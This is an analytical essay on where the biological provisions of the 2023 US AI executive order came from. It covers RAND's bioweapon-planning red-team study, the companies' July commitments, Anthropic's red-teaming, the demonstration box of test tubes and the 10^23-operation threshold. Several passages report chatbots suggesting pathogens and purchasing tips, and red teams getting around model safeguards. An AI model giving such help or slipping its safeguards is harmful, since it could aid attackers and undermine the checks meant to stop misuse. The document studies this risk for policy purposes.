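These differences aren't evidence against RAND's involvement. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new legal powers, while a president has to work with existing ones, such as the Defense Production Act and the conditions agencies attach to grants. Any draft RAND wrote for an executive order would have had to be weaker than its advice to the Senate.

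The best match is the figure of 10^26 operations. A shared number is usually stronger evidence than a shared topic, but this one is not very distinctive. Alstott described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before", and the administration also wanted a threshold above existing models. Anyone who wanted a round figure somewhat above GPT-4's reported total would probably choose 10^26, the next power of ten. RAND may have proposed the threshold to the White House, the White House may have mentioned it to RAND, or both may have taken it from someone else.

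By Fist's estimate, the order's threshold for reporting computing clusters was about five times Alstott's example. Under Fist's other assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 chips could train a model past 10^26 operations in a little over six months without its owner having to report the cluster. If the drafters took the idea of cluster reporting from RAND, they or someone who reviewed their draft changed its scale considerably.

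The timing doesn't show much about RAND's influence either. Alstott testified 41 days before the signing, when officials had probably been drafting for some time, and a 111-page draft existed five weeks later. His testimony came early enough to affect the text. But if he was already helping the White House, he could have been telling the Senate what he had proposed to officials, or what he had learned from them. The ideas may also have been older than the testimony. Alstott noted that it built on testimony Matheny gave earlier in 2023, and Matheny had appeared before a House committee in June. RAND was therefore advising Congress on AI around the time officials said they were preparing orders.

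The order also resembles Alstott's Senate testimony in the departments it chose. He told the senators that no part of government had clear responsibility for an AI model that could get millions of people killed, and suggested that Congress could give the job to a new agency or to the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. The order gave all three departments work on dangerous models. Commerce collected the companies' reports, Homeland Security studied the CBRN risks, and Energy built the testing tools. These were the obvious departments to choose, though, so the White House might well have picked them without his suggestion.

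Cruz also checked only whether RAND's ideas appeared in the order. Checking whether the order's ideas appeared in RAND's testimony shows less overlap, especially for biology. Alstott warned that AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic, but both of his biological recommendations concerned DNA synthesis, and officials already knew about screening. He didn't propose the threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a National Academies study, a security review of federal data, or the use of research grants to make buyers choose suppliers that screen. Another witness at the same hearing, CSET's director Dewey Murdick, called for better management of genomic data.

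So even if the drafters had followed the testimony closely, they would have had to get the most unusual biological provisions from somewhere else. They could have got them from RAND in private, since the testimony is only a few pages long and Alstott probably didn't put every idea he had into it. But any argument for crediting RAND with those provisions has to rely on the reported drafts rather than the testimony.

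### RAND's experiment with chatbots

While officials were writing the order, RAND was testing whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The order's interim reporting rule covers company tests on nearly the same question.

The main comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) used 12 randomly assigned teams of three researchers, who played the part of attackers. In each of four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and another about a private military company, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Nobody did any laboratory work.

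Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and his co-authors then combined the biological and operational scores using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This gives a plan that is good in only one respect a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

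The chatbots made no clear difference. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, those with LLM A averaged 3.64, and those with LLM B averaged 2.96. Overall, teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one, but a difference at least this large would be quite likely to arise by chance if chatbots had no effect (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the 12 plans satisfactory.

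With so few teams, however, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the result is compatible with chatbots improving plans by half a point or more. Differences between the teams probably mattered more than the chatbots did. RAND added three teams to one scenario, and their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, the lowest and highest in the study. The top-scoring team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, but judging by its chat logs and its members' comments, it did well on biology by reading scientific papers carefully. Only four experts scored its plan, which did not go through the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

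RAND was more cautious in some places than in others. The report found no statistically significant difference, and from this it concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help plan an attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited the study as an example of the limitations of recent research, and noted that RAND had gone on to conclude that such models do not increase the risk of an attack. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a comparison of 12 teams.

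The safeguards are another problem. RAND gave its teams advice on getting around them, but it mostly measured how useful the chatbots were with the safeguards in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it fell back on the internet. The order's definition, by contrast, covers a model regardless of its safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the September hearing, told Alstott about a researcher who said his team had obtained bioweapon instructions from Meta's AI for $800 and a few hours' work.

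The final results can't have influenced the order, because RAND announced them in the newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* on 25 January 2024, almost three months after the signing. When Hassan asked about the risk on 19 September 2023, Alstott described the experiment, said it was "not done", and declined to discuss intermediate results. But on 16 October, two weeks before the signing, RAND published an interim report by the same three researchers, subtitled *A Red-Team Approach*. It said that the chatbots had not given explicit instructions for creating biological weapons but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. Officials could have read this while finishing the order, but there is no evidence that it changed the text.

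RAND gave policy advice before it had the data. In the same testimony, Alstott said that existing models could already assist non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics. His claim doesn't strictly contradict the later result, since a chatbot can assist someone without giving them anything they couldn't find online, but it is much more alarming than the description his colleagues gave four months later. Murdick told the same senators that the information barrier was already extremely low, and that other measures, such as DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority. Officials who read the interim report would have found some support in it for Alstott's warning, and news outlets widely reported it as a warning. The final comparison of scores fitted Murdick's view better, but RAND published it only after the signing.

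In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that they could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. They examined the models' answers and did not compare teams with and without AI, so their work doesn't show that the earlier experiment was wrong about the chatbots of 2023. But it does suggest that the order's drafters were right to plan for more capable systems, whatever RAND had told them about existing ones.

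The experiment has no bearing on the lower computing threshold, because RAND tested general-purpose chatbots and that threshold was for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The experiment is relevant only to the interim rule on red-teaming, and RAND was not the only possible source for that rule. The rule covers the results of any tests "that the company has conducted", so whoever wrote it probably knew that some AI companies were already running their own.

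## What did AI companies contribute?

The order's interim rule on red-teaming closely follows a document that seven AI companies had negotiated with the White House three months earlier. The rule required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons and three other dangers. Companies also gave officials early evidence that chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon, and in April 2023 a contractor for one of them took a demonstration into the White House complex. It is much harder to show that any company influenced the order's other biological provisions.

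### From the May meeting to the July commitments

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The White House's list of participants (2023) also includes Reed, Zients, Prabhakar, Sullivan and Brainard, so the senior officials who met regularly on AI heard from the companies in person. They discussed transparency, how to evaluate whether AI systems are safe, and how to protect those systems from attackers, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). Biology was not one of the three topics, although it could have come up under evaluation.

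President Biden dropped in briefly and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed" to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The companies could reasonably have taken this as an invitation to propose rules, though he may only have been being polite.

In his interview with the Washington AI Network, Buchanan said officials called the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, then worked with the companies on them, and the companies returned with the result in July. By his account, the White House started the process and both sides contributed to the text. No drafts appear to be public, so we can't tell who proposed a particular clause.

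Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text was almost two months old by then, so the newcomers probably had little say in it.

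The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, with particular attention to five subjects, of which biological, chemical and radiological risks were listed first. They also promised to share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models could do.

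Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and any other model already released. The order's general computing threshold had the same aim, so the drafters may have taken that idea from the negotiations. They can't have taken the lower threshold for biological models from the commitments, which would normally exclude a biological design tool because it isn't more powerful overall than GPT-4.

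### The wording that carried over

The interim list in section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order looks like an edited copy of the companies' five subjects, which both documents list in the same sequence.

| July 2023 commitments | Interim list in the order |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways to "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | Biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors": "lowering the barrier to entry for the development, acquisition, and use" |
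| Cyber capabilities, such as ways to "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" |
| "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems" | "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" |
| The capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate" | "the possibility for self-replication or propagation" |
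| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | None |

The drafters very probably consulted the July text. The shared phrase about barriers to entry is weak evidence of this, but the shared combination of subjects is much stronger. Few people listing AI dangers from scratch would put tool use third, between hacking and self-replication. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, for example by running code or operating equipment.

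The order's drafters also dropped societal risks from the list, perhaps because section 4.2 relies on the Defense Production Act, and a national defense law is an awkward basis for requiring reports on discrimination. They removed chemical and radiological weapons from the first item and added "non-state actors". Anthropic's documents from that July refer to "bad actors", while "non-state actors" is a common term among security officials, so an official may have added it.

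The interim rule doesn't mention outside testers either. In expert notes from CNAS (2023), Caleb Withers had praised the commitments for emphasizing outside testers, because nobody had a straightforward way to find all of a model's dangerous abilities.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model resembles the July text less closely. Both cover the design, acquisition and use of weapons, and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. But the order adds nuclear weapons, and its third danger, the evasion of human control, is not one of the five subjects. The definition also refers to "non-experts", while the interim list in the Federal Register text refers to non-state actors. These groups differ, since a terrorist organization with a trained virologist is a non-state actor with expertise. Two drafters could have produced the mismatch, or one drafter working from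 two sources.

Even a very close match with the July text doesn't show that companies wrote the interim list, because the White House helped write the July text. Officials could have chosen the five subjects themselves, got the companies to agree to them, and reused their own wording in October. So we need to know who first proposed testing for biological risk.

The closest thing to an answer is in Anthropic's own statements. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic wrote in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that it was "pleased to advocate for and join" the commitments. It later wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had supported including red-teaming in them. Companies like to claim credit for safety measures, and "advocate for" could mean anything from proposing a clause to welcoming one that officials had already written. But Anthropic had been testing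 its models for biological risk since before the May meeting.

### What officials heard about chatbots

Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consulting firm, to red-team its models. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the firm had begun working with AI developers that February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023).

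His team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole process of developing a biological weapon. They asked each one at least ten times, because a chatbot can give a different answer each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

The team then ran a larger test, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, on versions that simulated the model's performance several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that by the following year there might be models that could truly help an attacker.

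Anthropic published its own summary in July. Experts had spent more than 150 hours on the project, using a version of the model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public product. The model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas studied. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing fairly fast. It also found that changing the model's training and filtering its answers reduced the danger, and it had done both for its public chatbot.

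Dario Amodei took these results to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he wrote that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said existing AI systems could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that AI systems could fill in all of them within two to three years if progress continued and companies didn't add safeguards. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

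The forecast extrapolated a trend in how well models answered questions. Nobody had yet shown that the answers would help an attacker more than a search engine would. Anthropic called testing this a very important experiment, and Casagrande told senators in December that no sufficiently large comparison existed. Anthropic also kept the details secret because they were sensitive. That was sensible, but it meant outsiders had to take the findings on trust from a company with an interest in seeming both powerful and careful.

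Some biosecurity specialists were skeptical for a different reason. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programs, told Semafor that developing such weapons takes hands-on skill that a model can't replicate. Casagrande replied that the models were much more capable at science than he had expected.

Amodei's testimony is a first-hand account of Anthropic privately showing its evidence to the government. He wrote that the company had "recently briefed a number of officials" and people at private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. He didn't say which officials, and the description of their reaction is his own, which he had a reason to make sound strong. His testimony can't explain why biology was in the July commitments, because he gave it four days after the companies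 announced them.

The warnings that officials heard from Anthropic, Gryphon and RAND in 2023 were also less independent than they may have seemed, because the three shared some of their evidence. Amodei supported his case by citing March testimony from RAND's president. Gryphon, which Anthropic was paying, also worked with RAND on its chatbot experiment. In December, Casagrande told the Senate that, in the preliminary results, teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but showed no significant difference on the science. RAND's final report, a month later, found no significant difference in the plans overall.

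Company findings have since become more worrying. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported in 2025 that a new model gave novices some help, although the best plan still had critical mistakes. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability on biological risk, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly warned Congress about AI and bioweapons, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

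University researchers gave similar warnings in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named pathogens that experts already considered threats and gave general advice on obtaining them. They refused only occasionally, and the groups got around those refusals without much trouble.

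The paper's conclusion is stronger than its method supports. In the abstract, the researchers wrote that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them. But they acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records, and that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, and they could search the web on their own devices. No group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much difference the chatbots made.

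Soice and colleagues recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, that developers remove dangerous papers from training data, and that all DNA suppliers screen their orders. The order did not require developers to do either of the first two, and its general computing threshold was far above the computing used to train GPT-3. Only the screening recommendation corresponds to a provision, and officials already knew that proposal well. The paper may have added to the general alarm, but it is an unlikely source for the order's text.

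### The box of test tubes

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who conceived the classroom exercise, also helped with Casagrande's briefing. It took place in April 2023 in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, according to Bloomberg's podcast about the meeting, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). Biden told his aides that month that AI should be a top priority, and the chief executives came to the White House a few weeks later. The briefing is the earliest dated occasion on which someone connected to an AI company showed White House staff evidence about chatbots and biological weapons.

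Riley Griffin, the Bloomberg reporter who uncovered the briefing, learned of it from officials who were present and spoke to several attendees, so we can be fairly certain it happened. But on the podcast she didn't name any of the officials, so we can't say whether Reed, Buchanan or anyone else who worked on the order was there.

Anthropic's connection is clearer. It had hired Casagrande to test its chatbot, Claude, and let him brief the government freely on what he found, according to a passage of Griffin's article quoted in *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a chemistry blog post. In that account, Claude suggested a pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials, Esvelt bought the synthetic DNA, and Casagrande put the box together. Nothing shows that Anthropic asked for the box.

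The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gave a different version, in which Esvelt used OpenAI's ChatGPT and packed the box himself, and an unnamed colleague took it to a White House meeting on biological risks. The two reports almost certainly describe the same box, but they differ on which company's chatbot supplied the instructions. The two men may have used both. The newspaper also reported that Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, but didn't say when.

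The box was a limited demonstration, because its contents were not infectious and making them so would have taken laboratory skill. Chemjobber thought it was absurd and wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. This is a little unfair, because the purchase did show that worrying DNA was not hard to buy. But that weakness is in how suppliers check their orders, and it existed before chatbots, so the box was arguably a better argument for the executive order's rules on DNA screening than for its rules on AI.

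No official in any of these accounts credits the briefing with changing the order. The closest statement is from Griffin, who told listeners that her reporting suggested the early briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government" on biological risk. The podcast's host then turned to the order Biden signed "just a few months after" the briefing. Griffin's judgment deserves some weight because she had talked to people who were present, but it is her interpretation of what anonymous sources told her. It also concerns the government's general attention to biological risk, and she didn't connect the briefing to any provision of the order.

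In a later interview reported by AlterNet, Buchanan recalled the order's "long section on bio" and said the Biden administration was "very alert" to the danger. The quoted remarks don't mention the briefing. He was advising Anthropic by the time of the interview, so he has an interest in how people see the company's early warnings, but that isn't evidence that he favored Anthropic when he was in government.

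### Did companies steer the rules?

One explanation for the interim list is that companies steered the government toward tests they were already running. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming when they made the commitments. Anthropic had spent months red-teaming for biological risks. The interim rule didn't require companies to run new tests or models to pass any, so complying would have taken little extra work for a company with a testing program.

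But Anthropic had publicly asked for much more. Amodei wanted the law to require that models be tested at regular points during training and meet certain standards before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also wanted stringent cybersecurity standards for storing models, which the order didn't set. His suggestion that NIST oversee the testing does resemble the order, which told NIST to write the red-teaming guidelines. NIST was an obvious choice, though, since measurement is its job and it had published a framework for managing AI risks in January.

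Amodei's proposals may have suited Anthropic very well, since strict testing rules help companies that already know how to test. But the order left out most of what he proposed, which is evidence that Anthropic had limited influence over it.

The other explanation is that companies accepted duties officials were going to impose anyway. The White House called the May meeting. In the July text it described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so they knew rules were probably coming. Buchanan said the order made companies hand over much more detailed test results than the commitments did. He also said it made sure they were "actually doing the safety tests", though the interim rule did not go that far.

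This explanation works well for the decision to make reporting compulsory, which only the government could take, but less well for the choice of biology as the first thing to report on. Casagrande had briefed White House staff before the May meeting, and Anthropic had briefed other officials by July. If officials wanted tests for biological risk by the summer, Anthropic's evidence may be part of the reason. They had other reasons, including RAND's warnings and their own experience of biodefense, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

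Most likely, companies, and Anthropic in particular, helped decide what the July list said about biological risk, and officials then shortened the list, limited it to security and gave it legal force. The evidence for Anthropic's role is good on access and timing, but it includes no document showing that the company proposed the biological item.

OpenAI's role is harder to judge. It attended the May meeting, made the July commitments and voiced similar concerns about biological weapons, but there is no public account comparable to Casagrande's of OpenAI briefing the White House on the subject.

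Companies that released their models openly had different interests. Meta, which let outsiders download the weights of its main models, was not at the May meeting but joined the July commitments. Joining did not require Meta to change its practice, because the commitment on protecting weights covers only "unreleased" ones. Five days after the commitments, Anthropic, which kept its weights private, warned that bad actors might extract dangerous biological abilities from openly available models by training them further. By November, according to Semafor, people had repeatedly cited AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for caution about open release.

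The order's definition reflects this concern to some extent, because it covers models regardless of their safeguards, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to closed models, so they stood to gain commercially if fear of bioweapons led to limits on open ones. But the order set no such limits. Section 4.6 only required the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

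Griffin also found that many people wanted smaller AI companies to be more involved in these discussions. The largest companies did most of the talking to government, and firms that specialized in biological data were heard less. None of the seven companies in the July announcement specialized in biological data, although Google's AI laboratory had built AlphaFold.

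## Who set the lower threshold for biological models, and were protein designers consulted?

Nobody has said publicly who chose 10^23 operations as the reporting threshold for biological models, or why. It was the only rule in the order aimed directly at developers of such models, and the figure was close to the amount of computation used to train the largest ones that existed in 2023. Protein designers, the scientists who use these models to invent new proteins, had contact with OSTP at least once and probably twice before the signing. There is no evidence that anyone mentioned the threshold either time.

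### What 10^23 operations meant in 2023

Researchers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. A token is a small piece of data, normally one amino acid in the protein's chain if the model is a protein model. They multiply by six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

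Many protein models work in the same way as chatbots, so the formula applies to them too. Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotech company, trained a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, with 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations

Training the model took six times the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the same total. The developers used 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At a steady pace, they would have passed the threshold in about four weeks.

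xTrimoPGLM-100B took about as much computing as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. That was small by the standards of chatbots, since the leading companies regularly trained models with ten or a hundred times more, but very large for a biological model. Epoch AI collected data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models, and xTrimoPGLM-100B was the only one it named as exceeding the threshold. More than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Models at the front of the field, such as Meta's ESM2-15B, had used 10^22 operations or more.

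The rule covered almost no biological models when Biden signed it, but the computing used to train such models had grown by a factor of eight to ten a year over the previous six years. If that continued, the successor to a model trained with 10^22 operations would reach the threshold about a year later, and the rule would soon cover the next generation of large biological models.

A threshold of this kind applies regardless of where the sequences come from, so a model trained only on plant enzymes would face the same threshold as one trained on viruses. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, 97 percent of the entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2 percent from viruses.

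The word "primarily" also left a large gap in the lower threshold's coverage. Galactica-120B, a scientific language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included two major biological databases. But most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably didn't apply, which left only the general threshold.

A developer could take this much further by including every known protein sequence in a general model's training data. Public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, with an average length of perhaps 200 amino acids, or 1.4 trillion tokens in all. A general model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so 86 percent of the data would still be something else. Training would use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations on proteins alone, fourteen times the lower threshold, and nobody would have to report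 it.

### A rule designed for chatbot companies

Few protein models had the tens of billions of parameters that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. ESM2-15B, one of the biggest, had only 15 billion.

But size is the less serious part of the mismatch, because a model has to be fairly large to use 10^23 operations. By the same formula, a protein model trained once on all 1.4 trillion known tokens would need about 12 billion parameters to reach that threshold. A smaller model could reach it only if its developer repeated the data or added a lot of DNA sequences.

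The definition's requirement of broad training data is harder to satisfy. Epoch AI classed xTrimoPGLM-100B as general-purpose, but only within biology. An official applying the definition strictly could say that training data made up only of proteins isn't broad, however many it includes. The lower threshold would then apply to hardly any of the models it describes.

Other parts of section 4.2 fit biological models badly too. In the Federal Register text, "companies" had to report on models, while "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" had to report computing clusters. Read literally, the order didn't require university laboratories, which build many of the leading protein tools, to report anything about their models. Companies also had to explain how they protected their model weights. This made sense for chatbot companies, but the developers of most biological models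 in Epoch AI's dataset had put their weights online for anyone to download.

The requirement to hand over red-teaming results would have produced little, because hardly anyone was red-teaming biological tools. Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no public evidence of such tests and no standards for them. They wrote this in *Bio x AI*, a set of proposals the Federation of American Scientists published after the order. They also thought the order's 270-day deadline for building evaluation tools would be extremely hard to meet for biological models.

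All this suggests that the drafters wrote the reporting rules with chatbot companies in mind, and that the biological clause came from a separate suggestion. The clause comes at the end of the sentence that sets the general threshold, and an editor could delete it without changing another word, which is consistent with this explanation. The different terms for biological data in sections 4.2 and 4.4 also fit it.

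The text suggests that the clause setting the lower threshold was added separately and, less strongly, that it was added late. A specialist could have proposed it in July as easily as in the last week of October. A full copy of the leaked draft would show whether the clause was already there on 23 October. A single drafter may also have written the conditions in a hurry, particularly since they were only temporary.

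### Where the idea of a separate risk came from

The clause rests on the idea that biological models pose a different danger from chatbots, which is easier to trace than the threshold. Four months before the order was signed, the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink set out this distinction in detail in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) and called the specialized models "biological design tools".

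Sandbrink argued that chatbots mainly lower the barriers to making biological weapons. He cited groups that had tried and failed for lack of knowledge. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist, for example, was a food microbiologist who tried to learn about anthrax as he went along. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, had a virologist with a doctorate but still made basic errors in its biological work. A chatbot that explained unfamiliar steps might have helped such groups.

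In his view, design tools would mainly raise the ceiling of harm. They are most useful to people who already have skills and a laboratory, and they might eventually let those people design pathogens worse than any found in nature. They could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States developed such weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. That reason would be weaker if designers could make an agent more predictable.

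He wanted urgent action on chatbots, including mandatory tests before release and limits on who could use the most dangerous capabilities. He thought the risks from design tools were less well defined and mostly still to come, so governments and developers should monitor them and consider restricting access to some of the tools. A duty to report large biological models is a form of monitoring, so the order's approach is broadly consistent with his.

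The agreement doesn't extend to the details. Sandbrink proposed no computing threshold. He thought it was unclear whether large models trained only on "biological sequence data" would bring major advances, or whether progress would depend on more tailored tools and on data about what the sequences do. The order uses the same phrase, but the phrase is common among biologists, and his sentence casts doubt on the main reason for having such a threshold. He also pointed out that small, specialized tools could be dangerous, such as a model for improving the viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A rule based on computing power would miss most of these tools.

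Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) drew much the same distinction in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report for NTI that used the term "biodesign tools". They interviewed more than 30 experts, discussed their preliminary findings at an online workshop in August 2023, and published the report in October. It isn't a fully independent source for the idea, because Wheeler had commented on Sandbrink's manuscript and Sandbrink took part in NTI's project.

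The report's list of 27 participants is one of the more useful documents on who was talking to whom that summer. It doesn't separate the interviewees from people who came only to the workshop, and it is too short to include everyone NTI interviewed. But it shows that several tool developers were involved:

| Participant | Organization |
|---|---|
| Rob Fergus and Antonia Paterson | Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold |
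| Michal Galdzicki | Arzeda, a protein design company |
| Lynda Stuart | Institute for Protein Design, University of Washington |

The list also included Jason Matheny of RAND, Rocco Casagrande, Kevin Esvelt, and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The only White House official was Greg McKelvey, OSTP's assistant director for biosecurity, who appears to be the McKelvey who later co-wrote RAND's 2025 paper on biological weapons. He took part in a discussion of biological models with some of their developers while the White House was preparing the order, so he could plausibly have passed ideas about these models to its drafters. There is no evidence that he worked on the order himself, and the participants' stated purpose was to discuss NTI's findings.

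Experts in that discussion expressed considerable doubt about computing thresholds. A few raised the possibility of controlling or monitoring access to powerful computers, but many were pessimistic that this would reduce biological risk, because developers could train many biodesign tools with modest resources and were working to reduce the computing they needed. Carter and colleagues recommended research on controlling computing, including whether it would remain a useful chokepoint, but didn't propose a numerical threshold.

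Those doubts concerned access to computers, whereas the order only required reports. Someone could reasonably think restricting computing power is futile and still want to know who is training the largest models. Even so, the experts' main objection applies to reporting too, since a developer who needs little computing power never has to report. NTI's project probably helped spread the idea that biological models deserved their own policy, but it's an unlikely source for the threshold.

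### The missing source for the number

No public source for 10^23 has turned up. It isn't in Sandbrink's article, NTI's recommendations, the companies' July commitments or Alstott's Senate testimony, which are the most obvious places for an official to have found it. The order includes no reason for the figure either. Someone may still have proposed it in a response to OSTP's request for views on AI strategy, or explained it in an interview that few people noticed.

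People who wrote about the order afterwards explained the purpose of the lower threshold but not its origin. The day after the signing, the newsletter Understanding AI described the lower threshold in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* (2023) as a precaution against future systems that could predict how to make a virus more dangerous. It called the general threshold "arbitrary" and gave no source for the lower one. Epoch AI analyzed the effects of the lower threshold at length but didn't say who chose it.

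The lower threshold for biological models, like the general threshold, looks like a round number chosen to sit just above existing models. If the drafters thought ESM2-15B and the models near it were the largest in the field, the next power of ten above their training compute was 10^23.

The obvious objection is that xTrimoPGLM-100B was already above the threshold. But its developers were Chinese and probably beyond the Commerce Department's reach, and few people had heard of it. Carter and colleagues' table of biological tools lists three Google Scholar citations for it, compared with 15,717 for AlphaFold 2. The drafters could have overlooked it or decided that it didn't matter. They could also have arrived at the number more crudely, by dividing 10^26 by a thousand.

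Neither method starts from evidence that biological models become dangerous at 10^23 operations, and no such evidence seems to have existed. Critics have said the same about computing thresholds in general. In *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press article published by KSL, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using them as a measure of risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, replied that the number of operations was by general consensus about the best measure available. They were discussing the 10^26 figure, and the case for a threshold is weaker in biology, where the experts NTI consulted thought that useful tools often needed little computing.

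Looking up how much computing biological models used took more work in 2023 than it does now, because Epoch AI added biological sequence models to its public database only after the order. But anyone who knew which papers to read, even someone who wasn't a protein designer, could have found the parameter and token counts and done the multiplication in an afternoon. RAND or one of the larger AI companies could have done it as easily as the White House.

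### What protein designers said, and when

The designers left a fairly clear record of their views, but nearly all of it dates from after the signing. Much of the field is connected to the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle. Its director, David Baker, won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, and his laboratory developed ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, two of the tools Sandbrink used as examples.

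On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order, the institute held a summit on the responsible use of AI in protein design. According to UW Medicine (2023), participants included academics from around the world and representatives of industry, philanthropy and government, among them OSTP. This is the best evidence of direct contact between protein designers and the White House before the signing. The announcement describes the meeting as a prelude to Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November and doesn't mention any discussion of the order.

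The summit probably came too late to have much effect, because the leaked draft was already two days old. An official could still have taken a comment back to Washington, and a single number would have been easy to change. But the designers had little reason to suggest a special reporting rule for their own models. If someone had shown them the clause, they would more likely have asked for a higher threshold or no special threshold.

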